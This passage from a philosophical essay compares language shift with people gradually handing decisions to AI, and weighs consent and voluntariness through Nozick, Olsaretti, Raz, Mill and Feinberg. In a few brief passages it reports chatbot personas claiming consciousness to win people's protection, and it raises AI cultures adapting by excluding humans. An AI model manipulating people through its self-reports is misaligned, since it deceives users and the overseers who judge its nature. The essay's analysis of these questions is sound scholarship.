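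The second scenario requires pleasures to lose their current uses. People dance and tell jokes partly to show others that they are healthy, clever or loyal, and future minds might do the same. Bostrom doubts this because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence with less effort, much as a bank learns more about a customer's wealth from account statements than from an expensive watch.

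Both scenarios also require fierce competition, which easy copying would create. An upload could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly. A population that doubled every day would grow a billionfold in a month, and since no economy could grow that fast, average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of existing. Hanson expects the same fall in wages if the law allows unlimited copying, but he welcomes strong selection. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes capitalism will push AI cultures to become more adaptive. A reader replied that the obvious adaptation would be to exclude humans altogether.

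The losers of such a competition can survive and even grow richer. Suppose beings who value music and friendship own 99 per cent of the world's wealth and increase it by 1 per cent a year, while pure competitors own the rest and increase theirs by 3 per cent. After about 234 years each group owns half, and the first group is ten times richer than when it started. After another 234 years the first group is a hundred times richer than at the start but owns only 1 per cent of everything. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the competitors would have used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that such a small minority could protect its property for long.

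Bostrom argues that private choices would not prevent this. A million people might want conscious, playful beings to exist in the far future, but each can make only a negligible difference, so each spends their money on something else. Families in the market town were in the same position with their language. A single country couldn't solve the problem either, because if it taxed outsourcing to protect richer forms of life, it would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that, if evolution tends in this direction by default, only a "singleton" could stop it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

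Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution doesn't tend this way. The remedy is also dangerous, because a power strong enough to decide which minds may multiply anywhere could take away the agency it was supposed to protect.

### The grandchildren who can judge

Competition between languages has never carried this risk, because whichever language wins, its speakers are conscious people.

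The grandchildren of people who changed languages can also judge what happened. A woman in Oberwart who speaks only German can resent her grandmother's choice, take Hungarian lessons or be grateful that she never had to hoe potatoes. The change influenced her opinion, since she grew up with its results. Carlsmith warns that almost anyone is glad to have been given their own values, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. But the woman in Oberwart shares with her grandmother nearly everything she would use to judge, including a sense of what makes a day tiring and what to hope for one's children. She can also talk to Hungarian speakers across the border and compare.

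Successors might be in the same position. If they were conscious and had kept enough of what people care about to understand the loss, language shift would be a fair precedent and their opinion of the change would carry some weight. If they had no experiences, the precedent would not apply, because no one would be left to approve of the change or regret it.

Asking them would not settle which was true. A system trained on human writing could produce a moving letter of thanks to its ancestors whether or not it felt anything. Kulveit notes that AI companies often instruct their systems to deny being conscious, while the chatbot personas that spread without supervision tend to claim consciousness and so win people's protection. In both cases, the system's reports depend on what its makers or its audience reward.

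The grandson who replaces his brain piece by piece is a harder case, because he was certainly conscious before. He would probably go on telling his family that he felt fine, but if the new parts did exactly what the old ones did, he would say this whether or not he still felt anything. Many people find it incredible that someone could lose all experience without noticing, and take this as evidence that the experience would survive. Kulick could find out how much Taiap a young man in Gapun knew by asking him for a story, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an artificial brain feels anything.

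## Whether the steps are voluntary

The couple in the market town changed languages to improve their child's prospects, and nobody threatened them. According to the first premise of the consent argument, their choice was voluntary, and so was every other step towards the loss. For the argument to apply to AI, people who hand their decisions to it must also be choosing voluntarily. Whether these choices are voluntary depends on how much pressure a person can be under and still choose freely, though some philosophers think the amount of pressure is the wrong thing to look at.

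### What makes a choice voluntary

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick holds that someone with only bad options can still choose voluntarily. The choice is voluntary unless other people limited the options by doing something they had no right to do. Limits set by nature do not make it involuntary.

Nozick imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and who rank the other sex in the same order. The most popular man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on until only the last two, Z and Z′, are left. They can marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the twenty-five others, but those people were entitled to marry as they pleased, so Nozick concludes that Z and Z′ marry voluntarily. He says the same of a worker who must take an unpleasant job or starve, provided everyone else has acted within their rights. The peasant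 men of Oberwart, whom local women wouldn't marry, were in much the same position as Z.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that, on this view, a justly convicted prisoner isn't forced to stay in his cell, because the people who locked the door had a right to lock it. Serena Olsaretti avoids this problem in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) by leaving rights out of the definition. For her, a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on objective considerations such as basic needs, so a rich man who hates flying economy isn't forced to fly first class.

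The word "because" is important here, as two of Olsaretti's examples show. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since no one would stop her, but she doesn't stay voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an electric fence. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the city has everything she could want and she likes it there.

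In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz is more interested in whole lives than in single choices. He describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, which requires certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He gives two examples of people without an adequate range. A man trapped for life in a pit, with enough food, can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing he decides matters much. A woman hunted by a wild animal on a small island makes momentous decisions all day, but all of them are about staying alive. Raz doesn't think autonomy requires any particular option, so people can be autonomous in a country where nobody earns a living as a blacksmith any more.

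A person's situation may shape what she wants. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls wants that shrink in this way to fit what is available adaptive preferences. They form without the person noticing, unlike when someone deliberately learns to live with a limit. The process also differs from learning through experience, and restoring the missing option is one way to tell the two apart. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the branch, he hadn't lost interest because of something he learned about them. Wendy's case becomes less clear if she lost interest in the outside world only because of the fence.

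### Punishment and the loss of land

Teachers in some Welsh schools, mainly in the nineteenth century, hung a piece of wood called the Welsh Not around the neck of a child who spoke Welsh. The child passed it to the next one caught speaking Welsh, and the teacher punished whoever had it at the end of the day. No law required this, and some parents approved because they wanted their children to learn English. In the United States, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs ordered reservation schools in 1887 to teach only in English, and staff at many boarding schools beat children for speaking their own languages. *Not always about you* (2022) concerns the Karuk of northern California, whose language has about 25 speakers. The oldest and most fluent speakers lived under government policies aimed at "linguicide", the deliberate killing of a language.

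A child who switches to English to avoid a beating doesn't do so voluntarily on any of these accounts, except possibly Nozick's, if parents had the right to authorise the beating. The case is harder twenty years later, when she is a parent and speaks English to her own children. She could speak Welsh without risking anyone's food or safety, so on Olsaretti's account she probably chooses English voluntarily. But she may think Welsh is shameful because a teacher taught her to, and Raz's requirement of independence from coercion gives a reason to doubt that the preference is fully her own. A survey of her household would record that she prefers English, but not how she came to prefer it.

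People also gave up languages because others had taken their livelihoods. Mufwene (2016), in *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, traces the order in which groups in North America shifted to the dominant European languages. Enslaved Africans and European indentured servants shifted first and hardly had a choice. Settlers from other European countries lived in their own enclaves and felt little pressure to adopt English until after the American Revolution. Native Americans lost more of their languages in the nineteenth century, as they lost land and the government moved different peoples onto the same reservations. They could not support themselves there, so they had to join the settlers' economy, where they saw the advantage of speaking English.

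Someone who left a barren reservation and learned English to get paid work made a sensible decision, and her employer may never have threatened her. But she had no acceptable alternative, so Olsaretti would call her decision non-voluntary. Nozick would have to agree, because settlers narrowed her options by taking land, much of which they had no right to. He thinks a choice can still be voluntary when other people limit the options by acting within their rights, as they usually do in a market, but not when they do it by theft. A defender of the consent argument therefore can't use his account to excuse much of colonial history.

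### Work, marriage and migration

Many languages have declined without anyone punishing their speakers. Wurm's *Language Death and Disappearance* describes this happening in very small communities in New Guinea. Young men leave for the towns to earn money and marry women who speak other languages. The young women who stay behind can't find enough husbands at home, so they marry into other groups. Neither set of children learns the language properly, and it dies with the old people who remain. Each marriage could count as voluntary under all three accounts. The women who stayed had fewer men to choose from, but only because the men had used their right to leave.

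Well-off families can also stop passing on their language. Mufwene reports that affluent urban South Africans who speak Afrikaans, a language with millions of speakers, are increasingly raising their children in English. English is the language of white-collar work and foreign investors, and many people associate Afrikaans with apartheid. These parents have money and a choice of schools, so it is hard to argue that they are acting involuntarily.

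Wurm finds that economic advantage rarely ends a language unless cultural and political influence comes with it. People in East Africa learned Swahili, and people in the East Indies learned Trade Malay, because these languages were economically useful, but they mostly kept their own. This suggests that the prospect of a better job is a stronger explanation for adding a language than for dropping one. When parents drop a language they could have kept alongside the new one, something else has probably made it seem less worth keeping.

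The history of Hakka, a Chinese language spoken by a minority in Taiwan, shows how easily the state's influence on private choices can be overlooked. For decades after the Second World War, Taiwan's schools punished children for speaking local languages such as Hakka, and the government restricted broadcasting in them. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) cites national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 that link breaks in the transmission of Hakka between generations to television, migration away from Hakka settlements and marriages to people from other groups. All three seem like private choices, but a family that watched television in Mandarin in 1980 was choosing from programmes that the state had already selected by language.

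### What predicts endangerment

*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) is the largest statistical study of the question. It covers 6,511 languages, over 90 per cent of those spoken in the world, and rates each on a seven-level scale of endangerment based on how people use the language and whether children are learning it. It tests 51 possible predictors of endangerment, including population, schooling, roads, laws, income, farmland and climate.

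Neighbouring languages tend to resemble one another and to face similar conditions, so treating each as an independent case would exaggerate the evidence. Bromham and colleagues therefore allowed for family relationships between languages and for their closeness on the map. They chose predictors using one part of the data, checked them against the rest, and estimated the final model on all of it. The model explained 34 per cent of the variation in endangerment. Five predictors were consistent both globally and regionally:

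| Predictor | Association with endangerment |
|---|---|
| More first-language speakers | Lower |
| More indigenous languages bordering or overlapping it | Lower |
| More roads nearby | Higher |
| More years of schooling | Higher |
| More endangered languages nearby | Higher |

Bromham and colleagues also found that languages with many neighbours were no more endangered than others, and that mountains and islands did not protect languages. This contradicts the common assumption that contact itself kills languages. National income and life expectancy didn't predict endangerment either, so wealth doesn't simply explain the link between endangerment and schooling or roads.

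The two findings on roads and schools do not establish that assimilation was voluntary. People travel along roads to find work and send their children to school to get on in life, but settlers and police also use roads, and some children went to school because the state took them. An additional year of schooling might have involved beatings, or it might have led to an office job or marriage to someone met in the sixth form. The figure is also an average for a whole country, so it is little help in explaining why any particular family changed languages.

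The model also has no measure of past coercion. Bromham and colleagues note that current data can't capture massacres, punishment for speaking a language or the removal of children from their parents. A language whose speakers suffered all three might appear in the data only as a small language near a road. They don't know how much of the unexplained 66 per cent such coercion accounts for.

People in similar conditions can also make opposite choices. Maitz (2011), in *On explaining language shift*, observes that religious and cultural separation helped the Amish in Pennsylvania keep their German. Hungary's Yiddish-speaking Jews were also markedly separate in religion and culture at first, but most had changed languages before the Holocaust. Maitz concludes that explaining language shift requires studying the psychology of the people involved as well as the social conditions.

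Two communities can stop passing on their languages through the same sequence of events but have different histories. *Toward a General Theory of Language Shift* (Frey 2013) compares Cherokee speakers in North Carolina with German speakers in Wisconsin. Among the Cherokee, paved roads, logging, tourism and public schools began to change community life around the 1910s. In Wisconsin, the changes included public schooling and new rules for dairy farms. In both places, parents eventually began raising children who spoke only English. But the German speakers' families had emigrated to Wisconsin, while the United States had taken most of the Cherokees' land and forcibly removed most of their people in the 1830s. On Nozick's account, that difference could decide whether the parents chose voluntarily, and someone who looked only at the roads and schools would miss it.

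### Ladefoged and Dorian on parents who drop a language

In 1992 the phonetician Peter Ladefoged published *Another view of endangered languages*, a reply to linguists who had urged their colleagues to help save such languages. He thought it paternalistic to assume that linguists knew what was best for the speakers. In Kenya he had met a man who spoke Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers, and asked whether his teenage sons spoke it too. The man said they understood it but spoke only Swahili. He smiled as he said so, and was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he didn't. Ladefoged wasn't prepared to say the man was wrong.

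Nancy Dorian, who had studied the Gaelic of Scottish fishing villages for decades, replied in the same journal in 1993. She argued that parents usually abandon a language after others have stigmatized it, and that their grandchildren, secure in the majority language, may regret what the parents did. Dorian (1998), in *Western language ideologies and small-language prospects*, writes that languages are "seldom admired to death but are frequently despised to death", and that in better circumstances people are usually strongly attached to their ancestral language.

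Stigma can make a choice less voluntary by changing what people believe. Years before Wurm wrote, one of the last speakers of Ainu, in Japan, told him that Ainu was doomed because, unlike Japanese, it couldn't be written. People can write down any spoken language, and they had already written down Ainu. The couple in the market town may also have been mistaken about school. Bromham and colleagues cite research in which children taught partly in their first language typically did better overall.

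But contempt alone doesn't kill a language. Mufwene points out that Jamaican Creole and Gullah, a creole of the south-eastern United States, have survived despite heavy stigma. He thinks this is partly because their speakers were shut out of the wider economy and valued their languages as a mark of identity. If he is right, and Wurm is right that economic advantage alone rarely ends a language, it may take both. People would then drop a language when those who despise it also control the jobs its speakers can hope to get.

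There is evidence of regret, but it is mostly anecdotal. ROTEL's *Cultural Impact of Language Loss* describes James Kim, a Californian who spoke only Korean until he was six. Under pressure from classmates, he began refusing to speak it, even to his parents, who knew little English. They never gave up on Korean and sent him to Korean school on Saturdays until he refused to go. At college he began to regret the loss. In MPR News' *The heartache and grief of losing your parents' language* (2021), the journalist Laura Yuen says she still feels a "weird sense of shame" because she can't speak her parents' Mandarin or Cantonese. Regret can't show that a choice was involuntary, since people often regret things they did freely. It is stronger evidence when it comes from learning a fact that would have changed the decision.

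Ladefoged's argument also assumes that the parents made a choice. Dorian compared siblings in two large families, one speaking Gaelic and the other Pennsylvania Dutch. According to Mondon's (2015) summary of her findings in *Small-Language Fates and Prospects*, both families had a sharp break between older children who commanded the language and younger ones who didn't. The Pennsylvania Dutch parents had decided to stop passing it on, but the Gaelic-speaking parents hadn't decided anything. No one forced them, but a linguist has no decision of theirs to respect. Dorian explains both breaks by outside pressure that had built up over a long period.

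The Dahalo father's smile fits either view. He may have compared two futures for his sons and preferred one, or he may have stopped caring about Dahalo once keeping it seemed hopeless. Elster's test would be to offer the sons a school that taught in both languages and see whether the father wanted it. Even if he did, that alone wouldn't have given a linguist the right to overrule him in the meantime. Dorian could be right about the stigma and Ladefoged about who should decide. Someone who accepted both views would try to change the school or the stigma and leave the decision to the father.

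### Suicide or murder

The same disagreement affects the words people use for language loss. In 1977 the linguist Norman Denison suggested that some languages commit suicide, in that parents stop passing them on. Tove Skutnabb-Kangas and others use "linguicide" or "linguistic genocide" for what states have done through schools. Leonard (2023), in *Refusing “Endangered Languages” Narratives*, objects that the usual way of talking about endangered languages plays down or omits the extreme injustices that endangered them.

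"Suicide" is misleading because it suggests that speakers wanted their language to die, and in Gapun they didn't. It also implies that speakers are responsible for whatever was done to them beforehand. "Murder" is accurate for a policy designed to eliminate a language, but sometimes there is no plausible murderer. According to *Africa's Endangered Languages* (2017), the most immediate threat to minority languages in sub-Saharan Africa usually comes from other African languages, not those of the colonisers. Calling that murder would treat people who adopted a neighbour's language as victims of a crime, when they may have had good reasons for adopting it.

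Both words also imply that the death is terrible. Davis (2026) shares that feeling but doesn't think it's obvious why anyone should regard these deaths as tragic. Whether the outcome is good is a separate question from whether people chose it freely.

### Adopting AI because competitors have

Suppose an accountant owns one of ten similar practices in a city. She would rather have people do the bookkeeping. While none of the practices uses AI, each earns its owner £100,000 a year. A practice that adopts it alone can cut its fees, take clients from the rest and earn £120,000. Once nine have adopted it, the tenth earns £80,000 if it does the same and £60,000 if it doesn't. Each owner therefore earns more by adopting AI whatever the others do, but when all ten have adopted it, each earns £20,000 less than when none had.

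Their clients pay lower fees, so the change may well be good overall. But the accountant's decision to adopt AI shows only that she prefers £80,000 to £60,000. She might still vote for a rule that banned all ten practices from using AI. Many firms would be in her position if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competitive pressure.

She then tells her staff to use the new system or leave. The accounts of voluntary choice differ over who acts voluntarily:

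| Who adopts AI | Nozick | Olsaretti | Raz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, who could live on £60,000 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compatible with autonomy |
| The same owner, if rivals built their system from stolen client files | Not voluntary | Voluntary | Compatible with autonomy |
| A bookkeeper who would otherwise lose his home | Voluntary | Not voluntary | A threat to autonomy if most of his choices are like this |
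| A bookkeeper who likes the system and would use it anyway | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compatible with autonomy if he has other worthwhile options |

The first bookkeeper opens the program on Monday morning because he can't afford to lose his job. On Nozick's account he does so voluntarily, because his employer and her rivals were entitled to act as they did. On Olsaretti's account the same act is not voluntary, because he had no reasonable alternative.

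Nozick's account also has the odd consequence that whether the owner's decision was voluntary can depend on a fact she may never learn. She faces the same fees and makes the same decision for the same reason whether or not her rivals stole the files, but if they did, her decision was non-voluntary.

Raz's account is the hardest to apply to a single decision, but it is the most useful for judging a whole society. The disappearance of bookkeeping by hand need not make anyone less autonomous, any more than the disappearance of blacksmiths did. It would be different if most kinds of work disappeared this way and people could choose only which company's AI to supervise. Raz says that a choice among hundreds of identical houses is no choice compared with one between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. A hundred similar AI systems might offer no more choice than the identical houses.

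After a few years the first bookkeeper may say that he never much enjoyed doing accounts by hand. He may have learned that he prefers other work, or, apart from any effect of using AI, his wants may have narrowed to fit the jobs that exist. An employer could test this by offering him the old work at the same pay, but competition gives employers little reason to do so.

The chosen account of voluntariness affects how much the first premise supports the consent argument. On Nozick's account, the premise may be true of nearly all commercial adoption of AI. But it is true because companies have the right to compete, which is close to what the second premise was supposed to establish. The bookkeeper's step can be voluntary in this sense even if he didn't want to take it and couldn't have avoided it.

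On Olsaretti's account, the premise is likely to become less true as adoption spreads. The first practice to buy the system could easily have done without it. If fees keep falling, the last practice might have to buy it or close, and closing would leave its owner with no other income. The early owners' free choices would then have left later owners without an acceptable alternative, just as the other couples' choices left Z with only one possible wife. Some steps towards the outcome would be non-voluntary even though nobody had threatened anyone.

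A defender can reply that a non-voluntary step isn't necessarily a wrong. Daisy has no one to blame for the desert, and perhaps the bookkeeper has no one to blame for the market. But unlike the desert, the market has rules that people make and can change. The ten owners could ask their professional body or parliament to require a human bookkeeper on every account.

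## Whether people can consent to losing later choices

The accountant who adopted AI because her rivals had could still go back to human bookkeepers if she was willing to earn less, but other choices take away the means of going back. The consent argument's second premise, that a voluntary step wrongs no one, seems most plausible when the step affects only the person who takes it. But someone who freely gives up the power to choose later may later have a complaint against whoever holds her to the agreement, even if nobody wronged her when she made it. Philosophers have mostly debated this through the extreme case of a person who sells himself into slavery.

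### Selling oneself

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends people's freedom to do as they like in matters that concern only themselves, even if they come to harm. Mill makes an exception for slavery contracts, which he thinks the law is right to treat as void. His main reason is that we should leave a man's choices alone because they are evidence of what is good for him, or at least bearable. A free labourer who turns up for work each morning shows that he still prefers the job to leaving it, but a slave's turning up doesn't show this, because he isn't free to leave. Mill adds that selling oneself defeats the purpose of letting people run their own lives, and that the principle of freedom can't require anyone to be "free not to be free".

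Taken literally, that last argument rules out too much, since having a child or joining a monastery also ends some freedoms for good. Mill accepts that ordinary life requires people to limit their freedom in many ways. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose version Sneddon discusses, bases the case against slavery contracts on the need to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. That does not settle how much of this liberty a person must keep.

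Nozick takes the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery and answers, "I believe that it would." It would also let people bind themselves permanently never to make such a sale. But no one may choose these things for others. He notes that if everybody contracted out of the free system, it would stop operating until the next generation came of age. He assumes that the next generation would start out free, which people who had handed their economy to machines could not guarantee.

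Nozick also imagines people selling their rights one at a time. In the summary by Essential Scholars (2023), these include the rights to decide whom to hire for certain services, which countries to buy goods from and which drugs to take. Whoever holds a majority of the shares in a person's rights has authority over that person. Essential Scholars objects to critics who conclude from this that people could sell themselves into slavery, but Nozick accepts such sales outright later in the book. Someone selling one small right, such as the choice of a plumber, has no reason to think about slavery, and selling rights piecemeal is closer to what people do with AI than selling them all at once.

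*The Libertarian Case for Slavery* (Philmore, 1982) appears to agree with Nozick. It argues that a lifetime labour contract differs from an ordinary job mainly in its length, and that a worker could leave at any time by paying damages. "Philmore" was the economist David Ellerman, who explains in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* that he wrote the article ironically, to show how superficial the usual liberal objections were. If a worker can leave by returning part of the price, his staying is again evidence that the contract suits him, and Mill's main reason against such contracts no longer applies. But the worker can't use the damages clause if he would owe more than he could ever earn.

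### The right to give up one's freedom

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, separates two things that Mill tends to conflate: how many options a person has, and her right to decide about her own life, which Feinberg compares to a country's sovereignty. Rescuers who drag a man out of a police state against his will give him more options but violate his right to decide. A woman who gives away all her money exercises that right but leaves herself with fewer options.

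Feinberg thinks a person can even give up the right to govern himself. If Canada's parliament voted unanimously to join the United States and other powers stopped it with threats, those powers would preserve Canada's independence but violate its sovereignty. Feinberg makes the same point about a man who agrees to become a slave in return for ten million dollars, paid in advance to medical research. The man is sane and knows what he is doing, so stopping him for his own good would infringe his autonomy.

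Feinberg thinks the harm to third parties and public life is still reason enough for courts to refuse to enforce the contract, since enforcement would mean hunting down runaways and prosecuting anyone who helped them. He also argues that nobody can give away duties owed to others. If a master orders a voluntary slave to kill someone and the slave obeys, the slave is still responsible for the murder. By the same reasoning, a minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends is responsible for what she signs.

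These arguments fit AI imperfectly, because nobody would use force to stop the woman with the assistant from giving it up. If she couldn't go back to making her own plans, it would probably be because she had forgotten how, or because banks and employers had stopped dealing with people who had no AI assistant. She might find it hard to name anyone who was holding her to the bargain. She would have a better complaint against a company that deliberately made leaving difficult, for example by refusing to hand over her records.

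### Marriage, emigration and the mast

A contract to become a slave is easy to judge in one respect, because it has so little in its favor. Ordinary commitments are harder to judge because they also close off later choices, but much of their value can depend on that.

A marriage is worth more to both partners if neither can abandon it on a whim. Wilhelm von Humboldt proposed that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to. Mill largely agrees about the law but thinks Humboldt oversimplifies the question. A husband or wife has built a life on the other's promise, and there may be children, so someone can be legally free to leave and still have strong moral reasons to stay. Divorce also doesn't restore the earlier position, since a woman who leaves after thirty years can choose only how to live from then on.

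Emigration can be even harder to undo. A nineteenth-century labourer who sailed from Ireland to America knew he might never see his parents again, but it would be odd to say that he couldn't consent to this. He gave up some choices and gained others, and once he landed he could decide where to work, whom to marry and whether to move on. Nozick would have a central authority protect everyone's right to leave a community, though he admits that this gets complicated if they owe the community for their education or would be abandoning a family. The young women who left peasant life in Oberwart were similar to emigrants. People who hand decisions to AI would be too if they gained other choices worth having, but they would be more like the slave if they also handed over the power to decide what to do next.

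People also restrict their later choices to protect themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Odysseus that the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it anyway, so he has his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. Feinberg thinks the crew are right to obey the first order, because Odysseus gave it with a clear head and pleads for release under the influence of the song. Feinberg would generally follow whichever request is more voluntary, so if a man gives an order in a rage and calmly withdraws it the next day, his friends should respect the withdrawal.

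The hard cases are those in which the earlier and later requests are equally voluntary. Feinberg takes one from Derek Parfit, about a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later. In middle age he has lost his socialist ideals and begs her to let him keep the land. Feinberg holds that she has a plain duty to refuse, though she might be right to break her promise out of pity if keeping it would make him permanently miserable.

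The legal philosopher Donald Regan suggests that someone whose values have changed enough may, for some purposes, be a different person, whom the earlier one had no right to bind. Feinberg replies that promises would then make no sense, and neither would remorse, since a reformed murderer can repent only of what he himself did. This reply seems right about most people who change their minds, but less clearly right about someone who has replaced much of his brain. If Regan's view applies to such a person, the second premise is doubtful, because the earlier person's consent would cover only himself, and his successor could complain as any third party could.

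People can also use precommitment to resist delegation. A person who expects to become dependent on an assistant could ask her family now to make her do her own accounts every January, however much she protests. Odysseus's plan was safe partly because it ended once the ship had passed the island. If he had told the crew never to untie him, he would have had to trust them for the rest of his life.

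### How informed a first step can be

Feinberg requires consent to be informed, and some choices make that difficult. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change what she cares about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first effect with durian, a fruit that people either love or hate. Someone who has heard that it smells like dead rats still doesn't know what it tastes like, or whether she would enjoy it.

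Paul's main example is a woman deciding whether to have a child, which, unlike tasting durian, often changes a person's goals in life. She can't know beforehand what it will be like for her. Her current preferences can't settle the matter either, because having the child may replace them. If she judges by her present values, she ignores her future self, who will live with the result, and if she judges by her future values, she relies on values she doesn't yet hold.

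The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out several replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already knows a lot about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could gradually work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly attributes the difficulty to details that don't occur to us, just as few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. These replies are fairly convincing about parenthood, because there are billions of parents to watch and question, but they are less helpful for an implant that nobody has had.

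Statistics can sometimes stand in for experience. Sarah Moss gives the example of a woman who learns that half of all mothers found childbirth miraculous, and so seems to know that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous too. But suppose that only 10 per cent of those who declined an epidural said the same, and she hasn't decided whether to have one. She no longer knows her chances, because she doesn't know which group she belongs to. People deciding whether to hand their economy to AI have even less to go on, since no group has done it. Villagers in Papua New Guinea could at least have visited a place where the children already spoke only Tok Pisin.

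A person can also be transformed by a series of small steps, none of which is transformative by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love this way. Smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't change a person's life, but after decades together she may look back and find that she could never have imagined what she has become. Likewise, the woman with the AI assistant could know everything relevant about booking a train while knowing very little about where the bookings would lead.

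Feinberg quotes Richard Arneson's view that a person who chooses voluntarily takes on responsibility for the foreseeable consequences to herself. When she let the assistant order her groceries, she accepted the occasional wrong delivery, and perhaps that she would get out of the habit of planning meals, but not that she would one day be unable to plan her own life. Her consent to the first step is still valid, but it can't justify the later ones. Each later step needs its own consent, which she will give after the previous steps may have altered her values.

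A defender could reply that the danger is foreseeable now, since researchers have published warnings about it. Anyone who has read them and keeps delegating is knowingly taking a risk, as people do when they agree to surgery. Mill would probably accept this. He says a bystander may pull a man back from a bridge that is certain to collapse if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Feinberg similarly allows the law to protect people from their own choices only when those choices are less than substantially voluntary, according to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Being unable to imagine the last step can't be enough to make a choice less than substantially voluntary, or nobody could validly agree to have a child.

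### The autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a more specific way consent can reduce later freedom, which they call the autonomy trap. A person agrees to let AI developers use her data, and this makes possible systems that later limit her choices in ways she could not have fully appreciated when she agreed. They give three mechanisms. A platform may build a profile of her that affects what she sees and how others see her. A lender may use her financial history to class her as a bad risk, which can keep her from getting a loan or a home. A model may imitate her voice or writing and produce things she would never have said.

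The permission is hard to take back. Developers can delete a recording, but what a model learned from it may remain unless they retrain the model, and even retraining may not remove everything. A voice actor who agreed to narrate audiobooks could therefore hear a copy of his voice endorsing a politician and have no practical way to withdraw his voice.

Pistilli and Trevelin's argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often the trap occurs or how much freedom people lose. The voice actor is their most convincing case, because nobody could have made the copy without his recordings. Lending is less convincing, because a lender can often make much the same prediction from other people's records, so an applicant's own consent may make little difference to her. Some applicants also get better terms because of their data. It is harder to dismiss the voice actor's complaint by pointing to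 his consent, because he agreed to one use of his voice and was harmed when someone else put it to another.

### Approval after the fact

Even if the people who result from the changes are content, that doesn't make the changes legitimate, because legitimacy depends on how an outcome came about. A surgeon who takes out a sleeping patient's tonsils without asking had no permission when he operated, even if she thanks him later. She can forgive him because the complaint was hers, but a successor can't forgive on behalf of the people it replaced. Later contentment mostly bears on the separate question of whether the change was good.

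Contentment with a change is sometimes good evidence that the change was good, and sometimes worthless. Mill's point about the slave suggests asking whether the person would still approve if the change had been bad. If so, their approval is very weak evidence that it was good.

A man might grow up despising a neighbouring people, whom his father calls dishonest, then work alongside them for years and become ashamed of his old views. His values have changed deeply, and he couldn't return to the old ones if he tried. But if his neighbours had been as dishonest as his father claimed, he would have found out at work and would not now be glad of the change. He can also explain his mistake to someone who still makes it.

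A satisfied addict may be just as sincere when he says a drug is the best thing that ever happened to him. He would say so whether or not it was ruining his health and marriage, because the drug produces much of his approval. His opinion would be more credible if he still held it after a year without the drug.

The contented descendant of people who changed languages falls between the two. A woman in Oberwart who speaks only German, and who had no say in the change, would have noticed if German had left her poor or friendless, so her contentment is good evidence that it didn't. It is poor evidence that nothing valuable was lost, because she would not have noticed the absence of jokes and songs she had never heard.

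| Who approves | Would they still approve if the change had been bad? | What their approval shows |
|---|---|---|
| A man who has lost a prejudice | Probably not | The change was probably good |
| A satisfied addict | Probably | Very little |
| A contented descendant of language shifters | Not if it had harmed her daily life, but probably if the harm was to things she never knew | Her life is going well |
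| A successor designed to be content | Yes | Nothing about whether the change was good |

One can apply the test by telling people how they came to approve and what they gave up, or by letting them try the alternative for long enough to get past the first unpleasant weeks. One can also compare people who lost a great deal with people who lost little. If both groups are equally content, their contentment isn't a measure of the loss. Contentment still has value in itself, and a happy successor would be better than a miserable one, but its happiness wouldn't show that people were right to make way for it.

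*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* describes users whose approval would probably fail the test. They are in a state of preference inversion, meaning that they would rather keep delegating a task they can no longer do alone, and they discount or deny the loss. Denial makes their approval unreliable, because a person who would deny any loss will sound equally satisfied whether or not she has suffered one. We should be able to find out by asking her to do the task alone. If she fails, admits it and still prefers the machine, she is no longer denying the loss, and her preference deserves more respect than before.

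Preference inversion is also an untested theoretical proposal. The model behind it predicts that people's unaided performance will hold up fairly well as they delegate more, then fall sharply once they pass a "surrender threshold". A steady decline would count against the model, but researchers would have to follow individuals to tell the difference, because averaging many sharp falls at different times can produce a smooth curve. The same paper also predicts that people will relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. A person in this state could therefore recover if she had the time and wanted to, but she would first have to accept that she had lost something.

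## Children and later generations who never consented

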